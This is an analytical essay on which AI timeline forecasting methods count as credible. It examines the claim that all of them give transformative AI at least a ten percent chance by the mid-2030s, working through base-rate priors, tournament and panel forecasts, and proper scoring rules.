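# Criteria for counting an AI timeline forecasting method as credible

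## The ten percent claim and what would refute it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A timeline forecast states how likely an AI milestone is by given dates, such as a 10 percent chance by 2036 and an even chance by 2060. A forecasting method is a repeatable way of arriving at such numbers. Different methods produce different forecasts, and they include polling AI researchers, modeling the computing power that a human-level system would need, calculating base rates from the history of other technologies, and asking panels of people with good forecasting records.

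Some writers claim that every credible forecasting method gives transformative AI at least a ten percent chance of arriving by the mid-2030s. If they are right, nobody can justify delaying preparation by citing a credible forecast that the chance is negligible. But several published methods give less than ten percent, so whether the claim is true depends on which methods count as credible.

### Where the figure comes from

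The claim goes back at least to May 2016, when Holden Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky then led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and the figure helped determine how high AI ranked among its causes. He considered the 10 percent figure moderately robust, but was highly confident only that the probability was at least 1 percent. He had reviewed expert surveys, extrapolations of trends, and long discussions with a few AI researchers about which technical problems remained open. He wrote that all of this evidence had major flaws, but none of it supported a figure below 10 percent. This is already close to the ten percent claim as people make it now, because it covers every class of evidence he could find as well as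 his own best guess.

Karnofsky deliberately defined the milestone loosely, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in several ways, such as by doing, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Readers still tended to imagine something too small, so Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. In his charts, the change after the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) fairly objects that, even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what a change "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution would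 look like.

Fuller numbers followed in 2021. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, estimated a chance of more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Behind these figures stood a table of what he called forecasting angles, three of which came with probabilities:

| Angle | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% | Human-level machine intelligence |
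| Biological anchors (the cost of training a model as large as a human brain) | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% | Transformative AI |
| Base rates | 8% | 13% | 20% | Artificial general intelligence |
| Karnofsky's overall estimate | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds | Transformative AI |

The remaining angles concerned how surprising a short timeline should be. One was a projection of economic history that implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Another was a review of past AI hype, which Karnofsky thought people exaggerate.

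The estimate in the base-rate row is below ten percent. Open Philanthropy produced it by asking how likely an ambitious technology is to succeed in the first year of attempts, then adjusting for the years of failure since. Forecasters call this an outside view because it relies on the record of similar cases, whereas an inside view relies on the details of the case at hand. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who expects a startup to become the next Google. An outside view of that prediction starts from the vast number of startups that did not become the next Google, while an inside view considers this founder and this product.

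The 8 percent figure in Karnofsky's own table may not refute the ten percent claim. He listed it under the burden of proof, as a starting point that evidence about AI should then move rather than as a rival forecast, and the range around it ran from 1 to 18 percent. He also pointed out that the figure is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and that transformative AI might arrive without it. The point about milestones is the better defence. Calling the figure a starting point does not stop the calculation behind it from being a forecasting method, since it takes stated inputs and returns a probability by a date. But the gap is only two percentage points, and a milestone easier than AGI could close it.

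Karnofsky acknowledged that no robust expert consensus supports a 10 percent chance by 2036, though he wrote that none contradicts it either. The question has no dedicated field of experts. It draws on neuroscience, growth economics, the history of technology and probability theory, and no job or degree covers all of these. He did not think AI researchers could fill the gap alone, just as oil or solar companies could not be the only forecasters of climate change. He also disclosed that many of the reports in his table came from Open Philanthropy itself, and argued against waiting for a consensus to form. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later compared five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and wrote that there are no experts who can say when AGI will arrive.

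### Every method, or all of them together

The ten percent claim has two readings that are easy to run together. Suppose that three methods count as credible. A survey gives transformative AI a 20 percent chance by the mid-2030s, a model of computing costs gives 15 percent, and a base-rate calculation gives 4 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

On the strict reading, the claim applies to every admitted method, so one exception refutes it. The base-rate calculation is such an exception, regardless of how good the survey is or how many other methods give high estimates.

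On the pooled reading, the claim is about the weighted average of the admitted methods' estimates, so one low estimate refutes it only if that method gets enough weight. With equal weights, the average is 13 percent and the claim holds. If the base-rate calculation gets two thirds of the weight and the other two methods get a sixth each, the average drops to 8.5 percent and the claim fails.

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability from method *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight, with the weights summing to one. The strict reading requires the smallest *p*ᵢ to be at least 0.10, while the pooled reading requires the sum of the products *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ to be at least 0.10. The strict reading implies the pooled reading for any weights, but the reverse does not hold. Karnofsky's 2016 remark that no class of evidence supports less than 10 percent is close to the strict reading. His 2021 estimate is a pooled judgment, so it could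 exceed 10 percent even though one row in the table gives 8 percent.

An admission rule, meaning a rule for which methods count as credible, also affects the readings differently. Excluding a method gives it a weight of zero. In the example, excluding the base-rate calculation turns the strict reading from false to true, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The same exclusion moves the equally weighted average from 13 to 17.5 percent, which leaves that reading true. Anyone who defends the strict reading therefore needs a reason for each exclusion other than the method's low number.

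### The same date, the same milestone

When Karnofsky wrote in 2021, "by 2036" meant fifteen years. At the end of 2026, about ten of them are left. A method's estimate can therefore fall below 10 percent simply because time has passed. If a method assumed a constant yearly chance and gave exactly 10 percent to the full fifteen years, it would give just under 7 percent to the last ten if the milestone had not arrived in the first five. On the same assumption, an initial 8 percent would fall to about 5.4 percent.

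Evidence about AI has pushed the other way. All five groups that 80,000 Hours compared had shortened their estimates in recent years. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, with a median date of 2038, though he mainly argues for keeping the whole range of dates in view. So a figure from 2021 needs redoing before anyone uses it as evidence about the mid-2030s, whichever side it seems to favour.

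A forecast's milestone is harder to pin down than its date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how much the wording of the milestone can change the answers from a single panel. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Experts gave on average a 24 percent chance to an impact on the scale of agriculture and 11 percent to one on the scale of the rise of humans, for a total of 35 percent for a change of roughly the size Karnofsky had in mind. The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, strictly defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave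 this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25 percent chance of happening by 2039. Multiplying these gives about 20 percent, which is rough because the product of two medians need not be any one person's view. A reader who took both the 35 and the 20 percent as forecasts of "advanced AI around 2040" would mistake a difference between the questions for a disagreement about the answer.

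In an older survey discussed by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047, but only a 20 percent chance that all occupations could be automated by 2079. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the answers would be decades apart, and the respondents may not have thought the questions through.

The conditions attached to a forecast also matter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives separate dates for an automated coder, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and for superintelligence, all assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. These dates leave out the chance that governments slow development. A method that includes this chance could give a lower probability even with the same assumptions about the technology.

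In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, Ord resists insisting on a sharp milestone everywhere. He replies that even with a checkable milestone such as "AI can replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs", one still has to forecast how that moment relates to the changes that matter, and the answer comes to depend on how hard the last one percent of jobs is to replace. He has a point, but a looser milestone makes the ten percent claim harder to refute, because it is easier to read a low forecast as being about something else.

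### The novice and the two experts

A reader who has to decide which methods to admit, with no field of experts to ask, is in a position that philosophers have studied. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two putative experts who contradict each other. The novice might be a juror listening to rival scientific witnesses. He cannot test their answers against his own opinions, because he has none on the subject or has no confidence in the ones he has. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that may still be open to him:

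- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

Writers on AI timelines most often propose four criteria for a credible method: track record, independence from communities that expect short timelines, explicit and checkable assumptions, and transparent reasoning. These largely overlap with Goldman's list, though the items do not correspond one to one.

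Track record appears on both, and Goldman suspects it may be the novice's best evidence. To use it, a novice has to know which past answers were right, and Goldman argues that this is possible because a statement can be out of reach at one time and obvious at another. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will know. The usual test for probability forecasts is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 10 percent should happen. (Goldman uses "calibration" differently, for judging other experts by one's own opinions.) Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments used short-range questions, and 80,000 Hours cautions that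 skill at them may not carry over to distant and radically new events.

Independence from communities that expect short timelines draws on two of Goldman's items, agreement and bias. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their opinions add no evidence to his. Goldman argues that when one expert already believes a hypothesis, a second expert's agreement is further evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Even if she agrees only 40 percent of the time, her agreement adds nothing if the rate is the same either way. For timelines, this means that five forecasts built on the same few arguments may provide little more evidence than one.

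Bias, by contrast, can distort even a single sincere opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Bias is also a concern with Karnofsky, who joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025 and whose wife is one of its cofounders and its president. 80,000 Hours, in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), notes that this gives him a large financial stake and makes it impossible for others to see him as independent. His 10 percent figure predates the job by nine years, so the job cannot explain it. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole research community shares, because a novice who seeks a second opinion there will meet the same bias.

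The other two criteria, explicit assumptions and transparent reasoning, both belong under arguments. Goldman says that a listener who is to be convinced by an argument directly needs grounds for believing its premises and for believing that they support the conclusion. Explicit, checkable assumptions state the premises, and transparent reasoning shows the steps from them to the final probability. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate lacked both. It rested on many undocumented conversations, and he said plainly that he did not expect it to convince outsiders. When the premises are too technical, a novice can still notice that one side keeps answering objections while the other never does. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of expertise, although a polished debater can fake some of it.

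No separate criterion covers appraisal by third parties, which is unsurprising because no field exists that could grant credentials on this question. The closest thing is outside review. Machine learning researchers reviewed the biological anchors report, and academics who work on uncertainty and probability reviewed the base-rate report. Karnofsky reports that some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but that none of these disagreements seemed to him to show a report contradicting a clear consensus.

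Goldman's evidence can give a novice reason to trust one expert more than another, so it translates naturally into the weights that the pooled reading requires. The strict reading also requires a minimum level of trust below which a method is excluded, and Goldman's list doesn't include one.

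## Forecasting methods that give less than ten percent

Excluding a method matters only if it would otherwise contradict the ten percent claim. The usual candidates are a base-rate calculation from 2021, two models built on the history of discoveries and of economic growth, and a forecasting tournament held in 2022. A 2026 survey on AI's economic effects belongs with them, because its growth forecasts look too modest for a transformation. These methods forecast different events for different years, so most of their figures need converting before anyone can compare them with ten percent by the mid-2030s.

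### A base rate for something that has never happened

The 8 percent in Karnofsky's table comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy. Davidson asks the reader to imagine going into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting, which AI researchers treat as the start of their field. Each year the isolated reader learns how many people worked on AI, how much computing power they used, and that nobody has built AGI yet. The reader must then estimate the probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

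The calculation starts from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the sun has risen on each of *N* days and you know nothing else about it, the rule puts the chance of a sunrise tomorrow at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. By 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20 percent chance over the sixteen years to 2036.

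Davidson rejects that answer because the same rule would have given absurd ones in 1956. It implies an even chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. His remedy is to keep the single imaginary success but allow many more imaginary failures. Call their number *b*. The chance of success in the very first year, which he calls the first-trial probability, is then 1/(1 + *b*), and after *m* real failures the chance for the next year is 1/(1 + *b* + *m*). Multiply together the chances of failing in each of the next *n* years, and almost every term cancels. What remains is a short formula:

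chance of success within the next *n* trials = *n* / (*b* + *m* + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *b* is 1. Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300, so *b* is 299. With one trial a year, 64 failures so far and 16 years to go, the chance is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 16/379, which is about 4 percent.

The 64 years of failure lower the estimate by less than one percentage point, since without them the formula would give 16/315, or 5.1 percent. Davidson concludes that "we have been trying for ages" is a poor argument for a very low estimate. Within his framework, anyone whose estimate is well below 5 percent must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

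So nearly everything depends on the 1/300, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson compared AGI with four kinds of achievement:

- Ambitious goals that a serious scientific field set out to reach. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. A conservative reading, which allows for the failures missing from such a list, gives AGI a 25 percent chance within a century of effort. That corresponds to 1/300. An optimistic reading gives 1/50.
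- Technologies that transformed work and society. These are so rare that he puts the yearly chance below 1/130.
- Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. He counts about ten and expects fewer than one in twenty of them to succeed within a decade, which suggests a ceiling of about 1/100.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1/170 a year. The data here are the best of the four, but proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI.

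Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives a 1.5 percent chance by 2036, 1/100 gives 8.9 percent and 1/50 gives 12 percent. The formula reaches ten percent at 1/81, which is less than four times his preferred value, so a disagreement only slightly larger than the one he allows for would raise the estimate above ten percent.

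Davidson's estimate rose when he treated AGI as more than one independent goal. It went from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two goals and 6.9 percent with a hundred, while he held fixed the chance of reaching them all within a century. Adding goals made success in the early decades less likely, which moved the probability to later ones. His calculation makes no assumption about how many goals were still unmet in 2020. Models that assign a probability to each remaining hurdle, such as the ten-step model by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, can give far lower estimates.

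### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial is crude, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. In a second version of the calculation, Davidson counts a trial each time the total researcher-years ever spent on AI grow by 1 percent. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same answer as in the calendar-year version. AI research has grown faster than that, by about 11 percent a year over two decades on his preferred measure, the number of peer-reviewed papers.

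At that pace, one year of AI research contains as many trials as about two and a half years in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The formula then gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 percent.

A third version counts a trial for each 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Its central figure is 15 percent, which is above the ten percent threshold. Davidson expected computing to get cheaper and assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach between $100 million and $100 billion by 2036, so those years would contain many trials. He also gave half the weight in this version to models that start counting failures much later than 1956, which reduces the effect of the long record of failure.

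For his overall estimate, Davidson gives the three versions equal initial weights and puts a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from any version that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. The result is 7.5 percent, which he rounds to 8. It matches the figure for research effort only by coincidence. The overall estimate ranges from 1 percent with cautious inputs to 18 percent with aggressive ones. Davidson set the weights by intuition, so a critic who cites his report against the ten percent claim is relying on Davidson's judgment as well as the formula.

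All these figures start from the end of 2020. If no system meets Davidson's definition by the end of 2026, there are 70 failures and 10 years left. The calendar version then gives 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 percent. The effort version falls to about 5 percent if research kept growing at 11 percent a year. He ran a similar update in 2021, when assuming no AGI by 2025 cut his overall estimate from 8.0 to 4.6 percent.

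The calendar version uses only one fact about the six years since 2020, that AGI did not arrive, so it would give the same 2.6 percent if AI had made no progress in that time. The versions based on effort and computing power would reflect faster growth in those inputs, but not what the inputs achieved. Davidson lists this omission among the framework's weaknesses and grants that some people consider evidence about how close AGI is, and how fast it is approaching, the most important kind. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It now looks more likely to make them too low. By May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, one model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80 percent success rate.

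### Counting insights and economic revolutions

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, includes two more low forecasts in its review of published timelines. The review dates from around the end of 2022 and treats transformative AI and AGI as a single milestone.

The insights-based model assumes that AGI requires a number of important discoveries. It starts with a probability distribution over the share that researchers have already made, then extrapolates a straight line through the discoveries since 1945. It counts only discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1990s neural network design for handling sequences such as text. The model gives AGI a 4 percent chance by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100, and does not reach 50 percent until after the year 3000.

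The method's weak point is its assumption that discoveries will continue at a steady rate, which Epoch AI notes could be wrong in either direction. Discoveries may slow down if researchers have already made the easy ones, or speed up as more money and people enter the field. More fundamentally, a count of discoveries is a poor guide to the date if larger models and more computing power can close most of the gap without new ideas.

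The phase-transition model builds on the economist Robin Hanson's work on the rare occasions when the world economy moved to a much more productive way of operating. The model measures the gaps between these occasions in doublings of the economy, and uses them to estimate how many doublings will pass before the next one. The estimate depends heavily on the probability distribution assumed for these gaps, and there are very few past cases to fit it to. Forecasters must also guess how likely AI is to cause the next shift or soon follow from it, so the method relies on an inside-view judgment as well as an outside view.

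Epoch AI's review lists this model's probability as 3 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 21 percent by 2100. It also says the probability reaches 10 percent in 2042, which is inconsistent with the 2050 figure. Epoch AI derived some values in the review by fitting curves to the few points available, which may explain the discrepancy. Both figures imply a probability below ten percent in 2036.

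A third model in the review gives a low probability but does not contradict the claim. It estimates when scientists could simulate an entire human brain in detail, based on when hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience will all be ready. The chance is 1 percent by 2030 and reaches 10 percent only in 2047. Cheap brain simulations would transform the economy, but other kinds of AI could do so much earlier, so a late date for this route is weak evidence about the date for all routes together.

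### The superforecasters of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022, is the best-known source of low estimates based on human judgment. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast catastrophic risks and related questions. They worked in teams through four stages of deliberation. The incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline results with the institute, gives the closing date for forecasts as 31 October 2022, which was a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

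The timeline questions had far fewer respondents than the headline number. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Depending on the target date, 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered it, and only five of the experts specialized in AI. The median superforecaster gave a probability of 1 percent by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and 74.8 percent by 2100. The median expert gave 3, 45.5 and 85 percent.

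The tournament did not collect forecasts for the mid-2030s on this question, but a straight line between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts gives roughly 7 percent by 2036 for the superforecasters and 16 percent for the experts. Actual forecasts for 2036 could have been higher or lower. Still, the low estimate seems to come from the superforecasters rather than the tournament's design, because the experts went through the same process and their estimate is above ten percent.

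Another question asked for the date of "advanced AI". This meant a single system that could do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

The superforecasters' median date for a system that could pass all four tests was 2060, with a 90 percent interval from 2035 to 2120. Such an interval leaves 5 percent of the probability before its start, so they gave the system only about a 5 percent chance by 2035. The experts' median was 2046, and their interval began in 2029. The superforecasters' answer bears strongly on the ten percent claim, because a system could pass all four tests without changing the economy much. Anyone who thinks this milestone unlikely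 by 2035 should usually think transformative AI even less likely.

The lowest figure people quote, 3.8 percent for transformative AI by 2070, comes from a follow-up survey rather than the tournament itself. Between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 superforecasters answered the survey without incentives or discussion. It defined transformative AI as a world in which one year's output exceeds the best previous year's by more than 15 percent, a rate at which the world economy would double in about five years. The same superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance by 2070 to AGI, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. So a good part of the skepticism behind the 3.8 percent is about whether economic growth would be that fast, rather than about whether AI will become that capable.

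The number is unreliable even as a forecast of growth. The survey also asked for the chance of the same 15 percent growth by 2100, and the superforecasters' median was 3 percent, lower than their median for 2070. The experts' median fell from 16 percent for 2070 to 10 percent for 2100, and the median among the AI specialists in that group fell from 15 to 5. If the same people answered both questions and each was consistent, the later date could not have the lower median. Only one of the questions used the words "transformative AI", which may have raised the answers to it.

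The superforecasters' answers can also lower the estimate from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, the source of another row in Karnofsky's table, from above ten percent to below it. The model needs forecasts of inputs such as the price of computing and how much companies will spend on it, and some of the tournament's questions covered these. Combining the superforecasters' answers with Cotra's own assumptions about how much computing a transformative system needs gives a chance of about 3 percent by 2030 and 20 percent by 2050 that someone can afford the necessary computing. Cotra's original figures were about 8 and 46 percent. A straight line through the lower pair reaches about 8 percent in 2036.

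The superforecasters also had earlier work to draw on. One team's summary of its arguments cites Karnofsky's estimates and Davidson's 8 percent. Forecasters who expected a long wait pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI and to experts who thought that deep learning would need a fundamental breakthrough, while those who expected a short wait pointed to the language models of the previous year or two.

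### Forecasts of modest growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the American economy. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5 percent a year. Governments and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. Even in a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of around 4 percent.

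The survey's low median growth rate does not imply a low probability of transformative AI. Someone could give explosive growth a 15 percent chance and still have a median forecast of 2.5 percent, because the median hardly depends on the most extreme cases. The survey also covers one country, while the tournament's 15 percent threshold concerned the world.

The study by Karger and colleagues bears only indirectly on the claim. They found that the experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A person can therefore expect very capable AI soon and still doubt that it will transform the economy. If transformative AI means an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, forecasts that cover only AGI may overstate how likely it is.

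The table compares the low forecasts. The last column is a rough conversion to the end of 2036, except where it gives another date.

| Method | How it works | Milestone | Published figure | By about 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors, calendar years | Base rate for ambitious research goals, lowered for each year of failure | AGI | 4% by 2036 | 2.6%, counting from the end of 2026 |
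| Semi-informative priors, research effort | The same, with trials set by growth in AI research | AGI | 8% by 2036 | 5%, counting from the end of 2026 |
| Semi-informative priors, combined | Weighted average of three versions | AGI | 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%) | 4.6%, given no AGI by 2025 |
| Insights-based model | Steady discovery of the ideas AGI needs | Transformative AI or AGI | 8% by 2050 | Below 8% |
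| Phase-transition model | Economic doublings between past revolutions | Transformative AI or AGI | 8% by 2050 | Below 10% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Team deliberation with incentives | Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 | About 7% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Team deliberation with incentives | "Advanced AI" (four tests) | 90% interval of 2035–2120 | About 5% by 2035 |
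| Follow-up survey, superforecasters | Individual answers without incentives | World growth above 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | Below 3.8% |
| 2026 growth survey | Median of individual forecasts | US economic growth | 2.5% a year | No probability |

None of these forecasts matches both the event and the date exactly, but that mismatch is only a limited defense of the claim. Transformative AI would have to be about twice as likely as AGI to raise the effort-based estimate from 5 percent to 10, and nearly four times as likely to raise the 2.6 percent estimate to 10.

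### Where the panels stand in 2026

Forecasting panels no longer give such low numbers. About once a month, the institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the median expert's answers implied the roughly 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 mentioned earlier. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the expert's middle year is 2050, with a 75 percent chance by 2065, and the superforecaster's middle year is 2047.

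If the experts' 20 percent is spread evenly over the years from the survey to 2039, about 16 percent falls before the end of 2036. If the yearly chance instead climbs steadily from near zero, the figure is about 12 percent. For the superforecasters, the same two assumptions give about 20 percent and just under 10 percent. Of these rough estimates, only the superforecasters' second figure is below ten percent.

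In 2022 the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was fourteen years later than the experts'. In 2026 their median year for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The milestones and the forecasters differ, so this change doesn't reliably show that anyone changed their mind. A better comparison uses the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the panel's question about AI's impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026. On a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9, the superforecasters' average expectation rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. By 2026 the superforecasters saw a 31.5 percent chance that AI's impact would be at least as large as agriculture's, and the experts saw a 35 percent chance.

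The wording of the panel's questions needs the same care as the tournament's. For one earlier question, forecasters estimated what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the closest match. The average expert expected 23 percent to choose the rapid one, according to a correction in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's report had at first presented this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. But a forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23 percent if they expected that share of colleagues to judge it rapid.

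*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, argues that respondents probably misread the question, and recommends also asking directly how likely each level of progress is. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings still held. It prefers questions that it can later score, and it can score a vote of the panel. The AGI question in the eighth wave asks for a probability, which avoids that confusion. But the event being forecast is still an agreement among panelists, so someone who expects AGI by 2035 and then a long argument over whether it counts would give a later date.

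## Past track record

A forecasting method has a good track record if its earlier forecasts scored well against actual outcomes. Goldman suspected that such a record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert, and for forecasts of weather or elections it probably is. Transformative AI is a harder case because it has not happened, so forecasts of its arrival have either failed or not yet come due. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Any track record people cite in this debate therefore comes from forecasts of something else, usually nearer or smaller developments.

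The ten percent claim is about the track records of methods, not those of the people or groups who use them. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, placed third among 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. That is good evidence about her judgment over a single year, but it doesn't test her model, which estimates when a company could afford to train a transformative system. The survey did not ask about that. The superforecasters of 2022 had an excellent record as a group on short-range questions, but their method for forecasting AGI, deliberating in teams about a technology without precedent, had no record. Extending a trend line, by contrast, has a track record as a method, regardless of who uses it.

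Davidson's base-rate formula has no scored record either. Someone could test it on the goals of other sciences, starting the count when each field began and checking the formula's forecasts against what researchers had achieved by a later date. But Davidson used similar cases to choose his first-trial probability, so a fair test would need cases he did not use.

### Scoring a probability

An event that a forecaster gave a 4 percent chance can happen without proving the forecaster wrong, so scores are most useful when averaged over many forecasts. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

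The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is zero if the forecaster was certain of that outcome, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, a forecaster can expect to do best by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper.

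The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on small probabilities, such as those in the ten percent claim. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2.3 percent chance, another gives it 8.6 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, which makes them look about equally bad. Their logarithmic scores are −3.8 and −2.5, and the gap of 1.3 is the natural logarithm of 3.7, which is 8.6 divided by 2.3. The 3.7 is a likelihood ratio, meaning the second forecaster gave the event 3.7 times the probability the first did. A novice who had trusted the two equally should now favor the second by 3.7 to 1.

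A count of hits is much less informative without the probabilities the forecasters assigned. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48 percent hit rate would show excellent calibration if the forecasters had been about 50 percent sure of each prediction, but poor calibration if they had been 90 percent sure.

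Scores are also comparable only when people answer similar questions. Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist who takes on only extremely difficult problems may have a worse record than a weaker colleague.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Before 2012, most evidence about AI forecasts consisted of anecdotes about famous failures. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied the forecasts systematically in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used a database of 257 predictions dating back to the 1950s. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected these by searching the literature. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

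The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which the predictor gave even odds, or the median expert's date when a source reported several opinions. He also marked each predictor as an expert or a non-expert. Using single years made the predictions comparable, but it discarded any probabilities the predictors had stated, so nobody can compute Brier scores from the result.

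The experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. So did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts (39 percent), and the overall pattern was almost the same in both groups. By 2012 fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

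Psychological research on expertise gives reason to expect little from experts' AI timeline forecasts. Experts tend to do well on repetitive tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the date of human-level AI faces a unique event and gets no feedback.

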